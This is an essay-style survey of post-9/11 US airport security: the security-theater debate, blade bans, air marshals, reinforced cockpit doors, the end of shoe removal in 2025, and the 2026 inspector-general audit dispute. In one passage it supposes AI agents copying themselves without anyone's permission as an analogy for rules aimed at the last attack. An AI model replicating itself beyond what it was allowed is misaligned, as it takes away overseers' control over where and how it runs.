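# Airport Screening After September 11: Security Theater, Rules Aimed at the Last Attack, and the Lesson for Bans on AI Agent Tools

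## Airport screening and the charge of security theater

Airport screening is the search of passengers and their bags for weapons and explosives before a flight. US airlines began to screen every passenger in January 1973, after a wave of hijackings. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, according to Rahmanan's *Newsweek* article *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026), though screening alone does not explain the drop. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), has run the checkpoints. Most of the rules that passengers know and resent, such as the limit on liquids, the use of body scanners and the former requirement to remove shoes, followed a particular attack or plot. Critics call much of this security theater. Defenders answer that screening deters attackers and blocks methods they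 would otherwise use again.

### The checkpoint before September 2001

In the summer of 2001, airlines were responsible for airport screening under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, and they mostly hired security companies to do it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony that Congress's audit office gave nine days after the attacks, reported that screener turnover averaged 126 percent a year at the 19 largest airports and reached 416 percent at one of them. One airport trained 993 screeners over about a year and had 142 left at the end. Pay was low. At another airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour while a fast-food restaurant in the same airport paid $7. In FAA tests in 1987, screeners missed one dangerous object in five, and they did worse as the tests became more realistic.

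The search was also narrow. Passengers walked through a metal detector calibrated for guns and large knives, and an X-ray machine showed the shapes of items in their carry-on bags. FAA guidelines barred blades of four inches or longer, so shorter knives could go aboard. The 9/11 Commission staff report *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* found that the airlines' guide for screeners barred box cutters from the cabin but allowed "pocket utility knives", without explaining how to tell them apart. Relatives without tickets could walk with a passenger to the gate, according to ABC7 Chicago's *How 9/11 terror attacks changed airport security, led to creation of TSA* (2021).

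The practice of writing airport security rules for the last attack predates the TSA. A computer program picked out some passengers as possible threats, but the airline then only checked their hold luggage for explosives. It did no further search of the passengers or their carry-on bags, because the FAA thought the most likely danger was a bomber who did not mean to die. That view reflected the last major attack on a US airliner, the bomb smuggled onto Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. The 9/11 Commission staff described both government and industry as "highly reactive" and observed that most features of the system had developed in response to specific incidents.

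### The TSA and the idea of layers

President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, 2001. The act created the TSA and, according to CHDS's *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, required federal screeners, checks of all hold luggage, more air marshals and reinforced cockpit doors. Of these requirements, only the switch to federal screeners concerned the passenger checkpoint. The TSA began in the Department of Transportation and moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003, according to its *Our History*.

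The TSA describes its work in terms of layers, separate measures that an attacker must get past one after another. The FAA had taken the same approach, with seven layers: intelligence, passenger prescreening, airport access control, the checkpoint, checked baggage, cargo, and security on board. TSA's *Inside Look* puts the later total at 20, some visible to passengers and some hidden. According to TSA's *Layers of Security*, each layer can stop an attack on its own, and their value is "multiplied" when they are combined.

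If security layers fail independently, an attacker's chances of getting past each one multiply. Three layers that each stop half of all attackers would let one in eight through. But independence is a strong assumption, because a careful attacker looks for a method that several layers miss for the same reason. On September 11, the FAA's watch list did not include the hijackers' names, prescreening was designed to find bombs in the hold, and security on board had deteriorated. The attackers, in the Commission staff's words, "really had to beat just one layer". The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one knows which of them could stop a given plan.

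### Two charges under one name

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, introduced the term "security theater" in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). According to Popik's *Security Theater*, the term covered countermeasures that provide "the feeling of security instead of the reality". The usual definition comes from Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), which describes measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". One of its examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with no bullets in their guns in the months after the September 11 attacks.

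Security theater can be worth paying for when people feel less safe than they are. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, discussed the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if someone carries a child out of the ward. Abductions are extremely rare, about 233 in the United States in 22 years, and Schneier thought the tags served mainly to calm the parents. By the same reasoning, he called the troops with empty guns "probably the right thing to do", since they got a frightened public flying again. Theater does harm when it leaves people feeling safer than they are, or when it takes money and time that real protection needs.

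People who call airport screening security theater make two different complaints. One is that a measure does not work, as when screeners look for guns and miss them. The other is that it works only against a method that attackers can abandon. A scanner that found every shoe bomb would answer the first complaint but not the second, because the next attacker could put the explosive somewhere else. Schneier's March 2006 essay *Airport Passenger Screening* opens with screeners who missed knives, guns and mock bombs in tests, and a few paragraphs later discusses terrorists switching from airplanes to shopping malls. Readers can easily take these for one argument, but they call for different evidence and different remedies. A covert test, in which investigators try to carry mock weapons through a checkpoint, can settle the first complaint but has almost no bearing on the second. Better machines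 and better-paid staff can reduce the number of missed weapons, but the money is wasted if the attacker has already switched to another method or target.

Only the first complaint strictly fits the definition. Schneier's *Last Week's Terrorism Arrests* (August 2006) stretches the term to cover the other, arguing that measures that depend on guessing the next plot will fail because the guess will be wrong. But such measures can help even when the guess is wrong. Suppose a shoe bomb would destroy the plane in 50 attempts out of 100, and the attacker's next-best plan would in 20. A rule that stops shoe bombs then prevents 30 disasters in every 100 attempts, even if every attacker switches. The rule is worthless only if the second plan works as well as the first, which has to be checked case by case. A switch of target can also be a gain, since a small explosion may kill everyone aboard an airplane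 but would be less deadly in most other places.

Schneier accepts much of this. In his March 2006 essay, he defends basic screening because it catches amateurs and copycats and adds enough uncertainty that professionals may choose another target. He opposes heavy spending beyond that point.

The argument was still going when the TSA turned 25 in November 2026. Schneier told Rahmanan that the improvements that mattered most were the reinforced cockpit door and passengers who know to fight back, and that "so much of everything else is security theater". Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, replied that screening is not theater, that passengers may never realize a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers could bring guns or explosives instead of knives. Price's reply is a good defense of having a checkpoint, which Schneier does not want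 to abolish, but a much weaker defense of any particular screening rule.

### Method-specific and method-neutral measures

The second complaint depends on a distinction between method-specific measures, which are aimed at one weapon, hiding place or technique, and method-neutral measures, which work whatever weapon or technique the attacker picks. Shoe removal is the clearest example of the first kind, and intelligence work is an example of the second. Schneier's favorite case is the 2006 arrest of plotters who meant to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Police in at least two countries had watched them for a long time and worked out who was talking to whom. Schneier argues that they would have caught the group whatever weapon or target it had chosen.

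Security measures that are neutral about the method of attack can still fail. The 9/11 Commission staff found no evidence that the FAA had credible and specific intelligence of the plot before September 11, and once intelligence had failed, stopping the attack depended on the later layers of security. Neutrality is also a matter of degree. A locked cockpit door protects against a hijacker with any weapon that cannot break it down, but not against a bomb in the cabin. A CT scanner, which builds a three-dimensional image of a bag, can reveal explosives in many hiding places, but only inside the bag.

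On the general point the TSA and its critics are closer than the quarrel suggests. After the failed underwear bombing of December 2009, an account of the agency's approach in International Airport Review warned that the adversary "will engineer around static defenses", and offered layers as the answer. A former head of the TSA, whom Blackman (2012) quotes, went further. Each measure had a reason and some security value, the former head wrote, yet together they showed an agency that "always finds itself fighting the last war". (Blackman's dry comment was that such ideas come to officials once they are out of power and have a book to sell.)

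Six cases make up most of the record.

| Plot | Year | Measure that followed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blades: the September 11 hijackings | 2001 | Ban on knives and box cutters in the cabin | In force |
| Shoes: Richard Reid's shoe bomb | 2001 | Shoe removal, compulsory from 2006 | Ended July 2025 |
| Liquids: the transatlantic airliner plot | 2006 | Ban on nearly all liquids for about six weeks, then the 3.4-ounce (100 ml) limit | In force in the US; gone at many UK airports |
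| Underwear: bomb on a flight to Detroit | 2009 | Body scanners | In use |
| Printer cartridges: bombs in air cargo from Yemen | 2010 | Ban on cartridges over 16 ounces | Lifted |
| Laptops: bomb on a flight from Mogadishu | 2016 | Cabin ban on large electronics on some flights to the US, 2017 | Lifted in 2017 |

When Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, dropped the shoe rule in 2025, she cited new technology and the layers of screening added in recent years, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). She did not concede that the rule's critics had been right. The department's announcement, in Albuquerque International Sunport's *No More Bare Feet* (2025), added that identity checks and the vetting of passengers' names would continue as before. BGR's *3 Items That Used To Be Banned By TSA (But Aren't Anymore)* credits CT scanners, among other advances,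 for the return of printer cartridges. CT scanners also let Heathrow raise its limit on liquids to two liters a container, according to Scientific American, and Which?'s *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026* lists Gatwick, Edinburgh and Birmingham among the other airports that have scrapped the 100 ml rule. Machines that can examine many kinds of items have tended to replace rules about a single object or substance.

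American passengers have seen less of this with liquids. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported in September that the 3.4-ounce limit "remains in effect". Fox 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026) reported that the TSA was considering an exception for full water bottles, but only at select airports and for members of PreCheck, its program of quicker screening for people vetted in advance. Passengers in ordinary lanes still have to take laptops out of their bags, according to Upgraded Points. That practice predates the 2016 bomb, since Schneier was complaining about it ten years earlier.

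### Three questions for each case

The table shows that rules followed plots, but not whether the rules were mistakes. Three questions help to decide that, and they apply equally to rules outside aviation. For example, if AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) began to copy themselves without anyone's permission, the same questions would apply to a ban on the software behind the first outbreak.

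Attackers usually depend on more than a weapon. The 9/11 Commission staff began by asking what al Qaeda had to do to complete its mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* lists five weaknesses that the hijackers exploited. One concerns small knives and lax screening, and the others include cockpit doors that were easy to force and an industry-wide policy of complying with hijackers.

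A security measure can remove something an attack needs, or only one form of it. A ban on knives removes one kind of weapon and an attacker can look for another, whereas a cockpit door that holds keeps hijackers out of the cockpit, which the September 11 plan required them to enter.

Evaluating a screening measure means asking how much money and passenger time it takes and what attackers did after it was introduced. The second question is harder to answer, because an attack that someone considered and dropped leaves no trace. Price made this point to Rahmanan in defense of screening. It is a fair point, but it could equally be used to defend a measure that deterred nobody. The TSA cited a knife that its officers had found inside a toothpaste tube at Dallas Love Field, which proves that they find hidden knives but not that the owner meant any harm. The firmest evidence comes from plots that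 went ahead, because they show which method the attackers chose once the previous one had become harder.

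## The September 11 hijackings: blade bans, cockpit doors and air marshals

In July 2001 Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, met the plot's go-between, Ramzi Binalshibh, in Spain and explained how the teams would take over the planes. The 9/11 Commission's final report (2004) gives Binalshibh's account of the conversation. Atta wanted to storm the cockpit 10 to 15 minutes after takeoff, when crews usually opened the door for the first time. He and two other pilots had carried box cutters on practice trips across the country without trouble, and he thought the teams would need no other weapons. He had no firm plan for a locked door. He mentioned taking a hostage or claiming to have a bomb, but he was confident the door would be open and did not think breaking it down was realistic.

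Binalshibh told this story in US custody, so it calls for some caution. But the timing of the first hijacking fits it, since American Airlines flight 11 took off at 7:59 and the attack began at about 8:14. The old cockpit doors were easy to force, as is often said, but if Binalshibh was right, that mattered somewhat less because the hijackers were counting on somebody to open them. Nobody knows how they got in on flight 11. The Commission thought they might have stabbed flight attendants to get a key, made one of them open the door, or lured a pilot out.

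### Blades, doors and the habit of cooperation

The hijackers' small knives were legal under the four-inch rule. In 1993 the authorities had rejected a proposal to ban all knives, because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have slowed the lines. When screeners found a small knife, they usually gave it back.

The hijackers used more than knives to take control of the cabin. People aboard two of the planes reported Mace or something like it, and passengers on three reported that the hijackers claimed to have a bomb, a claim that checkpoint screening cannot prevent. The FBI found no trace of explosives at the crash sites, and the Commission concluded that the bombs were probably fake.

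The bluff worked because crews had been trained to cooperate with hijackers. Under a policy called the Common Strategy, which the FAA had approved, they were to accommodate the hijackers, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. This was a reasonable lesson from scores of earlier hijackings, in which the hijackers usually wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. In the FAA's experience, the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. The training material contained no guidance for crews facing hijackers who meant to die.

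The Commission did not formally rank these weaknesses, but it came close when it wrote that even a hardened door "would have made little difference" as long as crews cooperated with hijackers. It quoted the head of the pilots' union's security committee, who had said in early 2001 that he would open a door as strong as a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. So the most important weakness was the policy of cooperation, which let a few men with short blades take control of a plane full of people.

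### United 93

That policy lasted less than two hours after the first hijacking began. United Airlines flight 93 left Newark more than 25 minutes late, and the hijackers waited 46 minutes after takeoff before attacking at 9:28. By then, planes had hit both towers of the World Trade Center. The pilots had received a United dispatcher's warning about cockpit intrusions four minutes before the attack, and the captain had just asked him to confirm it.

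The passengers learned of the attacks in New York by telephone. At least ten of them and two crew members spoke to people on the ground, and they discussed the attacks in at least five of the calls. According to one caller, they took a vote. At 9:57 they rushed the cockpit. Ziad Jarrah, the hijacker at the controls, rolled the plane from side to side and pitched it up and down to throw them off their feet. Just after 10:02, apparently seconds from losing the cockpit, the hijackers crashed the plane in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

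At about 9:00, a passenger on United 175 told his mother by phone that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the plane hit the South Tower at 9:03. The people on United 93 had more time and knew what the hijackers intended, though nothing about the checkpoints, the cockpit doors or the hijackers' weapons had changed.

The passengers never got into the cockpit, according to CBS News' *Life Or Death Drama On Flight 93*, although some of the victims' families believed they had. The cockpit recorder picked up the assault through the closed door, and Jarrah can be heard telling another hijacker to block it. The door protected the hijackers from the passengers for about five minutes. A later crash also showed that a cockpit door protects whoever is behind it.

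Official policy later followed the passengers' example. By 2007, according to GAO, a rewritten Common Strategy called for crews to defend the flight deck, and the TSA counted able-bodied passengers as a layer of security. Passengers and crew have since overpowered attackers whom screening had missed, among them the shoe bomber in 2001 and the underwear bomber in 2009. But resistance may now lead to a fight with a hijacker who only wants asylum, which the old policy would have avoided. Resistance also comes late in an attack. Everyone aboard United 93 died because the hijackers already had the controls when the passengers fought back.

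### The ban on small blades

After the attacks, the government banned box cutters, almost all knives and many ordinary tools from the cabin. TSA's *Prohibited Items; Allowing Small Scissors and Small Tools* (2005) began to loosen the ban in December 2005, allowing pointed metal scissors with blades of up to four inches and screwdrivers, wrenches and pliers of up to seven inches. Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, wanted screeners to concentrate on explosives and complained that they were searching many bags only to remove things that "do not pose a great risk", according to Michigan Public's *Airline Security Search Rules Revised* (2005).

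The pilots' union reportedly supported him. Bob Hesselbein, the chairman of its national security committee, argued that a passenger's intent makes an object a weapon, and that a terrorist could use a ballpoint pen as one (PBS, 2005). TSA officials accepted that scissors could hurt people in the cabin, but argued that nobody could hijack a plane with them any longer, given the hardened cockpit doors and the other layers of security.

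In 2007, GAO found no reported onboard incidents involving the newly permitted items in roughly the first 14 months. It rightly added that this did not rule out a future one. The promised savings in screeners' time appeared small. Screeners had found about 1.8 million sharp objects other than knives and box cutters in six months of 2005, but searching for them had taken each screener only about a minute a day. The better argument for the change was that the ban on scissors no longer did much to prevent a hijacking.

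The same argument applied to pocketknives, and in March 2013 the TSA tried to act on it. Hawley's successor, John Pistole, announced that passengers could carry folding knives with blades no longer than 2.36 inches (6 cm) and less than half an inch wide, if the blade did not lock and the handle had no molded grip. The length limit matched international guidance. The plan also allowed ski poles, hockey sticks and up to two golf clubs. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing nine days later, Pistole listed the questions his staff had considered, including how terrorists' methods had changed since 2001 and whether the new rules would make it easier to bring down an aircraft (*TSA's Efforts to Advance Risk-Based Security*, 2013). He maintained that a small pocketknife would not cause the "catastrophic failure of an aircraft", according to Security Magazine's *TSA Drops Plan to Allow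 Pocketknives on Planes*.

Flight attendants fought the plan from the start, and 133 members of Congress asked Pistole to withdraw it. On April 22, three days before it was to take effect, the TSA postponed it. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *TSA Announces Delay in Knife Policy* (2013) welcomed the delay but complained that the agency had not formally consulted front-line workers or its own advisory committee. The TSA dropped the plan on June 5 and said it would "continue to enforce the current prohibited items list", according to WVTF's *TSA Says It Won't Relax Carry-On Ban Of Knives, Other Items* (2013). By then it had trained its screeners in the new rule.

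Fear played some part in defeating the plan to lift the ban, which one poll found 90 percent of likely voters opposed. But the flight attendants had good reason to object, because they work on the cabin side of the reinforced door, and the TSA's own assessment rated small knives a high risk for certain attacks on passengers and crew. The agency argued that screeners who no longer looked for knives would get better at finding bombs, which would more than make up for that risk. Knives did add to the screeners' workload, and those at Los Angeles alone took about 1,400 pocketknives a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*. But when GAO reviewed the decision in 2015, it found that the TSA had never done the analysis to show that the benefit would outweigh the risk.

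The ban survived, but its purpose changed. In 2001 it was supposed to stop hijackings. By 2013 the strongest reason for keeping it was that it might prevent stabbings. That is a good reason, but it has little to do with September 11. It also seems inconsistent with the 2005 change, which lets a passenger board with four-inch pointed scissors but not a two-inch penknife.

### Air marshals

Air marshals are armed federal officers who fly among the passengers. On September 11 the United States had 33 of them, and they flew domestic routes only when traveling to or from an international assignment. According to Defense Daily, the program's budget rose from $4.4 million in 2001 to $545 million in 2003, and government inspectors then found hundreds of disciplinary actions, some for sleeping on duty.

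The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Future of FAMS* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing, describes the Federal Air Marshal Service more than two decades after the attacks. The exact number of marshals is secret, but one member of Congress put it at "several thousand". Another estimated that they covered 5 to 6 percent of daily commercial flights. The service received $735 million in fiscal year 2023 and asked for $843 million for 2025.

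If marshals were on 5.5 percent of flights at random, a hijacker would have about a one in 18 chance of meeting them. A team that seized four planes, as in 2001, would have about a 20 percent chance of meeting marshals on at least one. The true odds depend on the route, since the service tries to favor flights it considers riskier. Marshals are absent from most flights, but where they are present they have an advantage over a ban on blades, because they can respond to an attacker with any weapon or none.

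There is little evidence of how well air marshals work. No one has hijacked a US passenger flight since 2001, so marshals have had no hijacking to stop, and supporters of every security measure can claim some of the credit. Tina Won Sherman of GAO told the hearing that marshals were one of the few security measures whose effectiveness the TSA understood very little. By then the TSA had commissioned several studies of deterrence, after GAO recommended in 2017 that it find ways to assess it. John Casaretti, president of the Air Marshal Association, criticized Quiet Skies, a program that put marshals on flights with passengers who had triggered certain travel-related rules. He said he knew of no case in which it had identified a terrorist or uncovered a plot. Casaretti was not neutral, since he was lobbying to move marshals out of the TSA and into a law enforcement agency, but his complaint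 that marshals often did not know why they were on a particular flight is surprising for a service that is supposed to follow intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies in June 2025.

The best-known use of force by air marshals since 2001 was in December 2005, when they shot and killed Rigoberto Alpizar, a passenger at Miami airport. The marshals said he had claimed to have a bomb, but he did not have one.

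Marshals have also taken on duties that have little to do with hijackers. The government sent some to the Mexican border before 2025. Later, about 200 were working on deportation flights, according to Particle.news' *TSA Keeps 200 Air Marshals on ICE Deportation Flights Despite Security Concerns*, and a marshals' group complained to the department's inspector general that this took them away from counterterrorism. The TSA replied that it had kept up its coverage of commercial flights. For 2026, the White House also requested $4.7 million for TSA staff, including marshals, to help with security at the soccer World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary celebrations, according to AAAE's *White House Releases More Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Details*.

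### The reinforced door

Before 2001, FAA rules required crews to keep the cockpit door closed and locked in flight, which they did not always do, but the door also had to let people in and out easily in an emergency. In the weeks after the attacks, airlines fitted bars and bolts as a stopgap. In January 2002 the FAA issued a permanent standard and gave airlines until April 9, 2003, to meet it. The new doors had to withstand heavy blows, a sustained 250-pound pull on the handle, small-arms fire and grenade fragments. They also had to stay locked, with only the pilots able to let anyone in. The FAA soon applied the same deadline to foreign airliners flying to the United States.

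The FAA first estimated the cost at $12,000 to $17,000 per cockpit door, but buying and fitting one typically cost $30,000 to $50,000. At $50,000 each, doors for 6,000 airliners cost $300 million, a one-time expense apart from the extra fuel needed to carry the heavier doors. That is well under half of what the marshals cost in 2023, and the gap looks wider when each sum is divided by the lives it might save.

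Blade bans, air marshals and cockpit doors all responded to the same attack, and all three could be seen as rules aimed only at repeats of it. They differ in what they deny the next attacker. A hijacker who cannot bring a box cutter can bring scissors, break a bottle or pretend to have a bomb, and many flights have no marshal. Cockpit doors block a necessary step on every flight, because flying an airliner into a building requires control of it, and in 2001 that meant getting into the cockpit.

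A hijacker can still hold passengers hostage outside the door, and the door works only if pilots refuse to open it. That is why the Commission was right that a stronger door would have achieved little in August 2001. After United 93, pilots had a reason to keep it shut, since opening it to save one flight attendant might now lead to the deaths of everyone on board and thousands on the ground.

### Germanwings and the wrong person inside

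On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the plane to descend into the French Alps. The captain pounded on the door but could not get in. All 150 people on board died.

The lock had worked as its designers intended. In case the pilots pass out, crew members outside can type an emergency code on a keypad, and the door opens after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit responds. But a pilot inside can override the code with a switch that disables the keypad for several minutes, because a hijacker might force the code out of a flight attendant. Someone has to have final control over the door, and after September 11 regulators and manufacturers gave it to the person inside.

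There had been a warning in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out the co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard. Locking a pilot out can also save a flight. On a JetBlue flight in March 2012, the captain began to behave erratically. The co-pilot got him out of the cockpit and locked the door, and passengers held him down until the plane landed in Texas.

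It is hard to say how many of the Germanwings deaths were due to the reinforced door. Pilots had crashed airliners on purpose before anyone reinforced the doors. When EgyptAir flight 990 dived in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and tried to pull the plane up, but all 217 people on board died. US investigators blamed the relief co-pilot's actions, which Egypt disputed. But the Germanwings captain had several minutes, and with an ordinary door he would have had a real chance of saving the plane.

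Within days European regulators recommended that two crew members be in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant would step in whenever a pilot stepped out. US airlines already did this. In 2016 the regulators let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice. One objection was that it kept the door open for longer and brought more people into the cockpit. The more lasting changes were European rules that now require a psychological assessment before an airline puts a new pilot to work, and support programs for pilots in difficulty. French investigators did not recommend changing the lock. That design choice seems right to me, since any code that could have let the captain in over Lubitz's objection would also let in a hijacker who had learned it.

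### Secondary barriers

A reinforced door protects the cockpit only while it is shut. On longer flights pilots have to open it to use the lavatory, collect meals or change crews, and Atta had planned to take advantage of the door opening. For years the usual precaution has been for flight attendants to park a galley trolley across the aisle, according to Runway Girl Network's *US airlines get more time to install secondary cockpit barriers*.

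In 2018 Congress required a secondary cockpit barrier on each new aircraft built for US passenger airlines, according to the FAA (2022). The requirement does not cover planes already flying. The final rule, the FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers*, followed in 2023. It leaves the design to manufacturers, but according to Airways, the barrier must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, long enough for the crew to close and lock the cockpit door. It must also stop anyone from reaching through to touch that door, and it must let the crew see into the cabin.

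The rule requiring secondary cockpit barriers, which are meant to delay an intruder by five seconds, has been slow to take effect. It was to cover aircraft built after August 25, 2025, according to FlightGlobal. Airlines asked for two more years, partly because the FAA had not yet certified any barrier, and the FAA gave them one more year, as AVweb's *FAA Delays Secondary Cockpit Barrier Mandate* reported. That moved the deadline to July 31, 2026. JetBlue then asked for another year for its Airbus A220s because Airbus would not have a certified barrier ready in time, according to AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*. Horizon Air made a similar request for its Embraer jets.

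The pilots' union expected US airlines to receive more than 150 new aircraft with barriers by the end of 2026. The US fleet has thousands of airliners, and the 2018 law does not require airlines to refit the older ones, so many crews will rely on the trolley for years.

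## The shoe bomb, the shoe-removal rule and its end

Reinforced cockpit doors do not protect a plane from a bomb in the cabin. On December 22, 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, a British man named Richard Reid tried to blow up an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami, with 197 passengers aboard, using explosives hidden in his shoes. A flight attendant caught him, other crew members and passengers helped overpower him, and the plane landed safely in Boston. The explosives would probably have torn a hole in the fuselage and brought the plane down, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. Reid pleaded guilty, and in January 2003 a US judge sentenced him to life in prison.

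Reid had tried to take the same flight a day earlier, but airport staff in Paris found him suspicious, and French police questioned him for so long that he missed it. They let him go, and he flew the next day. His partner, Saajid Badat, who was also British, had agreed to blow up a second airliner in the same way but backed out. Badat pleaded guilty in London in 2005. The fear of another shoe bomb in the winter of 2001 was therefore reasonable.

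### How shoe removal became a rule

US checkpoints began checking shoes soon after Reid's attempt but had no formal rule for almost five years, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official* (2025). The TSA made removal compulsory in 2006, citing "a continuing threat", according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*. The rule was therefore less of a panicked reaction than people remember. Kip Hawley, who ran the agency then, has defended rules that block a method attackers have already tried.

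The shoe-removal rule also did little to protect flights like Reid's, which left from Paris, where the TSA does not run the checkpoints. The agency can demand extra checks on flights bound for the United States, but its officers enforced shoe removal at American airports. Many European countries never required all passengers to take off their shoes. Their screeners asked only some to do so, for example after an alarm. Travel Weekly reported that by 2025 many countries that had required shoe removal had dropped the requirement as their equipment improved.

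The TSA made its own large exception in 2013, when it let members of PreCheck keep their shoes on. Membership costs about $78 for five years, so passengers could pay to avoid the rule. The agency was vetting members instead of searching their shoes, on the assumption that a shoe bomber would not pass that vetting. It had allowed unsearched shoes on a large scale for 12 years before it extended the privilege to everyone.

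### Shoes on again

Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the rule on July 8, 2025, at a press conference at Reagan National Airport outside Washington. The change took effect immediately. Officers could still ask individual passengers to remove their shoes for further screening.

Besides the new technology and the layers of screening, Noem mentioned the TSA's explosives-sniffing dogs and the spread of Real ID, the federal standard for driver's licenses and other identity cards. Her department also wanted shorter lines and happier travelers, with the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics coming up, and promised that security standards would not drop.

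Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Dogs can smell explosives wherever a passenger has put them, but only at checkpoints that have dogs. Real ID helps an officer confirm who a passenger is, but that matters little if the authorities don't already know of the bomber. Noem also said that travelers without a Real ID would not specifically have to take off their shoes, so the new policy did not depend on it. It was plausible that lines would get shorter, but unclear by how much. Axios cited an average wait of about 27 minutes in ordinary lanes and less than 10 in PreCheck. Shoes explain only part of that difference, since PreCheck members also keep their belts on and leave their laptops in their bags.

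The most important reason Noem gave for ending the rule was that better equipment and procedures now allowed passengers to keep their shoes on. Investigators can test this claim because it is about what the checkpoint can detect. She did not argue that shoe bombs had become unlikely, or that a terrorist who could not use shoes would use something else, as Schneier had argued for years.

### The inspector general's audit

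Investigators were already testing it. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, is an internal watchdog whose staff sometimes run covert tests at checkpoints. On August 26, 2025, seven weeks after the rule ended, he sent Noem a Seven-Day Letter. Inspectors general reserve these for especially serious problems, and the head of the department must pass them on to Congress within seven days. His office issued its classified final report on November 1.

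The public learned of the audit on February 27, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the audit had found "significant" security risks in the new policy (Political Wire, *Kristi Noem Created Security Vulnerabilities at Airports*, 2026). The Journal's sources said that some of the TSA's full-body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the audit had concluded the policy inadvertently created a new vulnerability (Raw Story, *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*).

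Other accounts made the fault sound more widespread. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* changed "some" scanners to "many", and some later coverage dropped the qualifier altogether. This matters because a fault in a few old machines is a much smaller problem than a fault in most of them. Much of what these articles say about the scanners comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, as does the technical finding that Senator Duckworth later quoted in her letter, so the number of articles is not a sign of independent confirmation.

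The department and the TSA called the report misleading. According to IBTimes UK, they said they had carried out its recommendations, that the decision was based on careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations, and that more than 1,000 covert tests showed airports were no less safe.

### Thirteen readers and a missed deadline

The department's handling of the audit is better documented. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* drew on letters between Cuffari, Noem and the TSA. On September 18, 2025, Noem's department restricted a key finding, which it had classified as top secret, to 13 people: seven in the department, three members of Congress, two in Cuffari's own office and one in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. CBS News reported that no TSA leaders were on the list, although the TSA would have to fix the problem.

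Ha Nguyen McNeill, the acting head of the TSA, however, testified that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. Perhaps the restriction covered one finding and she read the rest, but the public documents do not show whether this is so. Cuffari complained about more than access to the report, writing in February 2026 that his office had been unable to "substantively engage" the TSA on the project since the September restriction.

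Some secrecy was defensible, because a list of things that scanners miss would help an attacker. Inspectors general have long kept the details of covert tests out of their public reports. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017), for example, published a short summary saying that it had found weaknesses at checkpoints and made eight recommendations, but not how often its testers got through. It is much harder to see how it helped security to keep the inspector general from working with the agency that ran the scanners.

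The department also had to tell Cuffari within 90 days of the final report whether it agreed with his findings and what it would do about them. That deadline passed on January 30, 2026, without an answer. He had asked for one in December and asked again in February and March. Ten years earlier, a different secretary had called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan within 24 hours of hearing the first results of covert tests, according to testimony to Congress by John Roth (2015), the inspector general at the time.

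Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had already implemented all the recommendations. On March 4 Cuffari wrote to McNeill that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. Noem may still have been right, since the TSA could have fixed the scanners or changed its procedures without sending him evidence. But Cuffari could not confirm that, and neither could Congress's auditors at GAO. Senator Chuck Grassley said they had been unable to get the report for their own review, according to the CBS News article *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* (2026).

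This dispute was part of a larger conflict between Cuffari and the department. In a March 2 letter to Congress, which Senator Gary Peters released, Cuffari accused the department of having "systematically obstructed" his office and listed 11 cases in which it had denied or delayed access to information. The shoe audit was not among them. The conflict is a reason to read both sides' statements with care, but it does not excuse the missed deadline.

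### Duckworth's demand and Mullin's defense

On the day the Journal's story appeared, Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, said that Noem should resign, be fired or be impeached, and he asked the TSA to explain whether and how it had closed the gap, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation's Aviation Security* (2026). Grassley, a Republican, also pressed Noem on the audit at a Senate hearing on March 3. She denied that her department had stopped Cuffari from speaking to some committees, as Axios' *Republicans grill Noem over her management of DHS* (2026) reported. Two days later President Trump announced that he was replacing her, and Markwayne Mullin took over the department later that month.

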